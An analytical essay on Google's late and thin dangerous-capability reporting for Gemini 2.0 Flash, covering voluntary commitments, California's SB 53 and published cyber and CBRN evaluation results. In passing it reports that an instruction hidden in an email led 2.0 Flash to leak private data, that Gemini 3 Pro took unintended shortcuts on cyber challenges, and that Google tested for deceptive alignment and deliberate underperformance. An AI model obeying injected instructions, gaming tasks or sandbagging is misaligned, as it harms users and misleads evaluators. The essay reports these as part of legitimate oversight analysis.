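Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published dangerous capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). The model must be Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Google had first published those results in mid-May.

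The dispute resumed in August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside organisations that test each model, with the dates of their tests. It now has 63 signatories. PauseAI UK is a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

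### Which criticisms apply to 2.0 Flash

The complaint about lateness applies with more force to 2.0 Flash than to 2.5 Pro:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First public release | 11 December 2024 | 25 March 2025 |
| First model card | 15 April 2025, after 125 days | 16 April 2025, after 22 days |
| Details of dangerous capability evaluations in the card | None | 28 April 2025, after 34 days |

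The date in the last row comes from TIME, which reported that Google had expanded the 2.5 Pro card with a 17-page document on particular evaluations. Google did not do the same for 2.0 Flash. In November 2026, the company's index still listed the 2.0 Flash card under 15 April 2025.

Woodside's point applies fully to 2.0 Flash. Google published the model's card eleven months after reporting the Gemini 1.5 results, and the card added no new ones. Bankston's worry about fine-tuned versions also applies. By February, Google was offering Gemini app users both the chat version of 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental variant that works through harder problems step by step. The extra reasoning could have made that variant more capable in dangerous domains, but the index of model cards has no entry for it.

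The complaint about outside testers, which rests on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, applies in part. Google told the OECD that the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 had included "a government body", which it did not name. Hassabis mentioned outside experts when he announced Gemini 2.0, but the 2.0 Flash card does not mention any outside testing. For 2.5 Pro, PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* stresses that Google failed to answer journalists who asked directly whether governments had tested the model. There is no record of a similar refusal about 2.0 Flash.

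Transformer's broadest accusation about 2.5 Pro, that Google had said nothing about safety, doesn't apply to 2.0 Flash, because Hassabis described the company's safety work in December, if only in general terms. The stakes were also lower, because 2.0 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model, and others of about the same ability were already available. 2.5 Pro was arguably the most capable model in the world when it came out, so nobody could judge it by experience with similar models.

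### Google's replies

Google's main explanation for the missing 2.5 Pro card was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that such releases were a limited way to collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch. According to TIME's summary of the interview, Google planned to publish a card with its safety test results at that point.

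Waiting for the final version of a model before publishing its card makes some sense. A model can change a good deal after its experimental release, as 2.0 Flash did between December and February, and a card for the early version would soon be out of date. Google also limited access at first, letting only selected partners use 2.0 Flash to generate speech and images.

The text version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was available to Gemini users worldwide on the first day, and someone seeking help with a cyberattack can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Responding to the Gemini 2.5 Pro release, the British parliamentarians wrote that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". None of the three agreements Google joined makes an exception for experimental releases.

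Even if accepted, Doshi's explanation does not account for the delay in publishing 2.0 Flash's model card after 5 February. Doshi said Google would publish a card once the model was ready for production. Google had declared it ready by that date but took another 69 days to publish the card.

Google also replied that it had tested its models before release. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that 2.5 Pro had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", without mentioning the Framework. In the 2.0 Flash model card, Google DeepMind makes a similar statement and does mention the Framework. If that statement is accurate, it answers the more serious charge, that Google released a model without knowing whether it was dangerous, but not the charge about publication. It may make the delay harder to excuse, since Google already had results it could have published.

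In August, a spokesperson told TIME that Google's models undergo checks by outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed UK AI Safety Institute), and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google confirmed to TIME that it had shared 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the public release. Both statements are true, but a reader of the first would probably assume that the institute tested the model before release.

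Google's third reply was to deny that it had gone back on its commitments. In April it called any such suggestion "inaccurate", and in August it told *Fortune* that it was fulfilling the commitments and stood by its reporting (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company has a real argument, because none of the texts contains a deadline for reporting on a model. A short delay can also be useful, because safety teams might rush the tests or cut back the analysis if companies had to publish everything on the day of release.

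That argument could justify a delay of a few weeks, but four months is much harder to defend. The White House commitment to publish reports is meant to help people understand the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. A report published after four months of public use doesn't serve that purpose, even if it technically meets the commitment.

Other companies also published late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. In late August 2025, TIME noted that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which was released in July. Google was far from the worst of these companies, but its 125-day delay for 2.0 Flash was much longer than OpenAI's 22 days for Deep Research.

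### Did the White House commitments apply?

The charge that Google broke its promise to the White House holds only if the model in question was within the promise's scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro fairly clearly was, because Google itself said that the model led common benchmarks by a wide margin. Whether 2.0 Flash was within scope depends on the meaning of "current industry frontier".

Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024)* can be used to test the wording. The research group combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, on which 2.0 Flash scores 135, second of the 94 models it tracks that were out at the time. An OpenAI model from September 2024 scores 136, an Anthropic model from October 133, and a Google model from late September, apparently the updated Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.

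2.0 Flash was almost certainly in scope if the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, since the models it had to surpass were well over a year old. If the frontier moves with the industry, a model in second place is not more powerful than the frontier, and Google had no duty to report on it. On that second reading, Google's duty to report depends on a single point on an index. Benchmarks can't rank models that precisely, and Epoch AI's present figures were not available to Google in December 2024.

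The fixed reading, which CNAS adopted at the time, better fits the models that the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) names as examples. The moving reading also has the odd result that a company could release a model almost as capable as the best available without owing the public a report.

The White House changed the wording within two months. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the eight companies that joined in September 2023 agreed to a version covering any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Google had signed in July and was not bound by this version. If it had been, the experimental 2.0 Flash would probably have been covered, since it beat 1.5 Pro on most benchmarks, but by the time 2.0 Flash became generally available,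 the experimental 2.0 Pro was stronger.

If the commitment applied, the card only partly met it. Google DeepMind named the safety evaluations and described the model's limitations, as the commitment requires, but did not discuss fairness, bias or other risks to society. The commitment also calls for the results of adversarial testing, and Google DeepMind gave only general findings from its assurance evaluations and none from its red-teaming.

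Nobody had the authority to settle such questions. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their promises. They scored 16 companies on documents that were public by the end of 2024. The average was 53 per cent, and Google was among the top six, which all scored at least 60 per cent. The researchers looked for evidence that a company had met each part of the commitments and did not check whether it reported on every model promptly, so Google's relatively good score is compatible with the missing card for 2.0 Flash.

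### What the law now requires

California has since made this kind of reporting a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The law sets the deadline that the voluntary agreements lacked. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, notes that the developer may also publish the report when it deploys the model. Large developers must publish a safety framework as well, comply with it, and review it at least once a year.

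If these rules had covered 2.0 Flash, Google would have had to publish a report by 11 December 2024, and perhaps another for the updated model in February. The experimental label would have been a weak defence, because the duty depends on deployment and Google could hardly claim it had not deployed a model that people around the world could use.

The law may also end the companies' older White House commitments, which they intended to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. It is debatable whether a single state's law is enough to do that.

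The law firm Steptoe says the nearest European equivalent is the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, and it advises companies to consider the two laws together.

SB 53 might not apply to every model like 2.0 Flash. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than one Newsom vetoed in 2024, and aimed at developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power. Google has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train 2.0 Flash, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have met the bill's threshold.

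## What was later published about Gemini 2.0's dangerous capabilities

Google DeepMind published one set of dangerous capability results for Gemini 2.0 Flash in a cybersecurity research paper a month before the model card. The technical report on Gemini 2.5, published in June 2025, gave more information about the 2.0 models. Google did not say in either document whether 2.0 Flash had reached an alert threshold, but together they give good reason to think it had not.

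### The March 2025 cybersecurity paper

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They wanted cyber evaluations to be more useful to defenders, because a company can't tell from a model's high score on a hacking exercise which defences to strengthen. They thought the main danger was that AI would let people with little money or skill carry out the parts of an attack that had required a lot of either.

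The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat intelligence staff. From these and records of past incidents, they chose seven typical attack patterns, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They favoured patterns that were common, did serious damage and could become easier with AI. They compared the seven patterns to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, and hoped that tracking the cost of the same attacks over time would show when AI was making them cheaper.

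The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that require the most time, money or skill. They used detailed records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage had been, relative to the others, in past cases. AI could put an attack within reach of many more people by removing a bottleneck, but helping with a less demanding stage changes little.

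Google tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks with 50 capture-the-flag challenges built by an outside firm, Pattern Labs. The firm had not published the challenges, so the model was unlikely to have seen solutions during training. The older tests, which Google also used for Gemini 1.5, included a published set whose solutions the model could have seen.

The model had up to 30 turns per challenge and could enter one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the simplest (which only check that a model can follow basic instructions), 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The hard challenges are difficult even for experienced practitioners.

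Success rates also varied by skill, at 40 per cent for avoiding detection, 30 per cent for developing malware, 11 per cent for gathering information and 6 per cent for exploiting vulnerabilities. These rates are consistent with solving 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, or 11 of 50 in total. With numbers this small, one more success would have doubled the rate for exploiting vulnerabilities.

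The researchers thought the model may have done better at avoiding detection because those challenges depend less on long sequences of exactly correct commands. In other challenges, it often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations of an approach that wasn't working.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that current AI mainly helps attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that 2.0 Flash could not give them "breakthrough capabilities". The results support that conclusion for the model as tested. The researchers ran it with two sets of agent software, their own and the vendor's, so poor software is less likely to explain the failures. However, a determined attacker could probably have got more out of the model, because 30 turns is a tight limit for a challenge with several stages and better software might catch some of the syntax errors.

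The main text of the paper contains no alert threshold and no finding on either of the cyber CCLs. The researchers mention the Framework only when they describe how Google develops safeguards. Yet their method suits the cyber uplift threshold in version 2.0 of the Framework well, because a model reaches that threshold if it cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, and the method's last step is to calculate a "cost differential score" for the model. That score would have shown how close 2.0 Flash was to the threshold, but the main text doesn't give one. The conclusion about speed and scale doesn't show how close it was either, since a model could cut an attacker's costs tenfold just by speeding up familiar work.

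In the paper, Google DeepMind published cyber results for a model in public use, so Thomas Woodside's complaint the following month that Google had last published dangerous capability results in June 2024 was not entirely accurate. But the model card did not include these results, and it is unclear whether the tests were among the Framework evaluations that the card mentions.

### Figures for 2.0 models in the Gemini 2.5 report

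Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* is dated 17 June 2025, 188 days after the experimental release of 2.0 Flash. It covers 2.0 Flash and the smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite as well as the 2.5 models. However, the summary of Framework results is for 2.5 Pro alone, and Google's text compares that model with its predecessors mostly in words:

| Area | Information about 2.0 models |
|---|---|
| CBRN, multiple-choice questions | Scores in charts; 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the best earlier model |
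| CBRN, open-ended questions | No ratings; 2.0 could already produce much of what experts saw from 2.5 Pro |
| Cybersecurity, older challenges | Numbers solved, in a chart; little change between 2.0 and 2.5 on the easy and medium sets |
| Cybersecurity, newer challenges | Results in a chart; the 2.5 models did significantly better |
| Machine learning research | No 2.0 score in the text |
| Deceptive alignment | No 2.0 score in the text |
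| Self-proliferation and persuasion | No results for any model |

Google published some of the earlier measurements behind its claim that 2.5 Pro had improved, but only for comparison with a newer model.

**CBRN.** Google's experts gave 2.5 Pro the same open-ended prompts as earlier models, and its answers were often more detailed. Google added that many of the concepts and responses were already accessible in 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt, so users of the older models already had access to some of the capability that the experts recorded in 2025. Google also wrote that "no current Gemini model" consistently or completely helped people through the key bottleneck stages. This presumably includes 2.0 Flash, in which case the statement is the closest the report comes to a CBRN finding on that model.

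Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones in Google's older set of cyber tests. Google saw little change from 2.0 to 2.5 on the easy and medium challenges, so the 2.0 models must already have solved most of them. The hard challenges were still too difficult for either generation. Google could no longer use these tests to distinguish between its models or to judge how close one was to a threshold.

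**Newer cyber challenges.** Google also tested 2.5 Pro on 48 challenges based on the March paper. They appear to be the same ones without the two simplest:

| Difficulty | Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Total | 9 of 48 | 27 of 48 |

The comparison is not exact. Google gave 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The main text of the March paper doesn't include the number of attempts for 2.0 Flash. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in 50. More attempts could therefore account for part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

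Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the CCL. A Gemini 2.0 model that solved a third as many challenges was very probably below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gives this inference some support. It states that 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think had "originally" reached the cyber alert threshold and that Deep Think had also reached the CBRN alert threshold, but it names no 2.0 model in either case.

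**Machine learning research and deceptive alignment.** Google tested 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that take human experts several hours. It wrote that the gap between Gemini and human experts had shrunk, which implies that it had tested an earlier model, but the text doesn't give the earlier score. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the alert threshold. It also did poorly on tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out and use the details of its own setting) and moderately on tests of acting without raising suspicion. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a generally weaker model, was unlikely to have reached thresholds that 2.5 Pro did not.

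That reasoning is weaker for persuasion, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's results had not tracked its general ability. The report also has no self-proliferation figure to compare with 1.5 Pro's 56 per cent success rate on milestones, although Google had presented Gemini 2.0 as a model for agents. Version 2.0 of the Framework did not require tests in either area because it had no CCL for them.

The clearest figures for 2.0 Flash itself are about content safety and security. When Google used automated attackers to try to draw out dangerous content, the violation rate was 25.2 per cent for 2.0 Flash and 43.5 per cent for an updated 1.5 Pro. In a separate test, Google hid malicious instructions in an email that the model had to summarise. The most successful of three types of attack made 2.0 Flash disclose private information in 98.4 per cent of scenarios. These results show serious weaknesses in a model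 that handles people's email, but they don't measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

### Outside testing of the 2.0 models

The 2.0 Flash card did not mention outside testing. Google explained in the 2.5 report that its programme for independent safety testers covers the most capable models with the largest gains, so when that report was written, the testers had examined 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but no Flash model.

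This is a reasonable way to use a small number of specialists. If 2.0 Pro was the stronger model and showed no severe danger, 2.0 Flash probably posed none either. But readers can't apply that argument, because the report's findings are about 2.5 Pro. The 2.0 model that outside groups tested has no model card.

### No separate report on Gemini 2.0

Google does not appear to have published a technical report on Gemini 2.0 alone, or a separate report on its dangerous capabilities. In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google described its ordinary safety tests as consistent with "the previous Gemini 2.0 releases and the Gemini 1.5 tech report", which suggests that the 1.5 report was the most recent technical report before that one. Google DeepMind lists model cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, but no other document on either model. The Flash-Lite card is dated 10 April 2025.

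Google had promised a full report once per model family, and it treated 2.0 and 2.5 as a single family called 2.X. By that definition, it kept its promise. Reporting by family saves work and makes related models easier to compare, but the first model in a family goes longest without a report and may get little space in it. By June 2025, Google's most capable model was 2.5 Pro, and readers had to infer 2.0 Flash's dangerous capabilities from comparisons.

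Google wrote that it had run its "full suite of evaluations" on 2.5 Pro because the model had improved markedly over 2.0 Pro. This implies that some models get fewer tests. The Framework evaluations mentioned in the 2.0 Flash model card may have been a smaller set, or may have relied partly on results for a related model. Either approach could be sensible for a cheaper model, but Google didn't say which tests it had run on 2.0 Flash.

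In the 2.0 Flash card, Google promised to publish further dangerous capability reports "at regular cadences", but it does not seem to have published one on Gemini 2.0 either. It has published much more about later models.

### Google's reporting since November 2025

Google DeepMind published a separate Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month as the model card. In it, the company gave its results, described its methods and summarised outside testers' findings. It reported allowing the model between 10 and 200 attempts at the cyber challenges, with access to web search. It also disclosed that the model had found unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 hard challenges it solved. The company's experts counted both because they thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way.

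Google DeepMind was also more open about which version of Gemini 3 Pro it had tested. It ran its full set of CBRN evaluations on a similar, earlier version, then ran limited tests on the final version to look for changes. Readers can judge whether this testing was enough, which they can't do for 2.0 Flash.

Google DeepMind worked with the same outside firm on a second set of cyber challenges because the original ones were becoming too easy. The second set simulates complete attacks and covers all seven patterns in the March 2025 paper.

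Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent model from the same faster, cheaper line, is a better comparison for 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026), names the version of the Framework that the company applied and gives a decision for each capability level. The model reached none of the critical levels and none of the lower "tracked" levels introduced in April, but it did reach the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber uplift.

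In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate, actionable information from 3.7 Flash throughout both scenarios. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. The card gives no numerical scores for the Framework tests, and its cyber entry contains little beyond the decision, but it links to a separate Framework report. This example also weakens the case for treating Flash models as a low priority, since by 2026 a fast, inexpensive Gemini model was capable enough to trigger two alerts.

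Google first released Gemini 4 Argon, part of its newest generation, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Google DeepMind's index dates the model's card 13 October, which may be the date of an update. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long. It has sections on outside testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation, and one on whether the model recognises CBRN tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Google also reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

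Google then made Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and announced a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It is unclear whether each model has its own Framework report or whether Google relies on the Argon report for the whole family, as it relied on a single report for the 2.X models.
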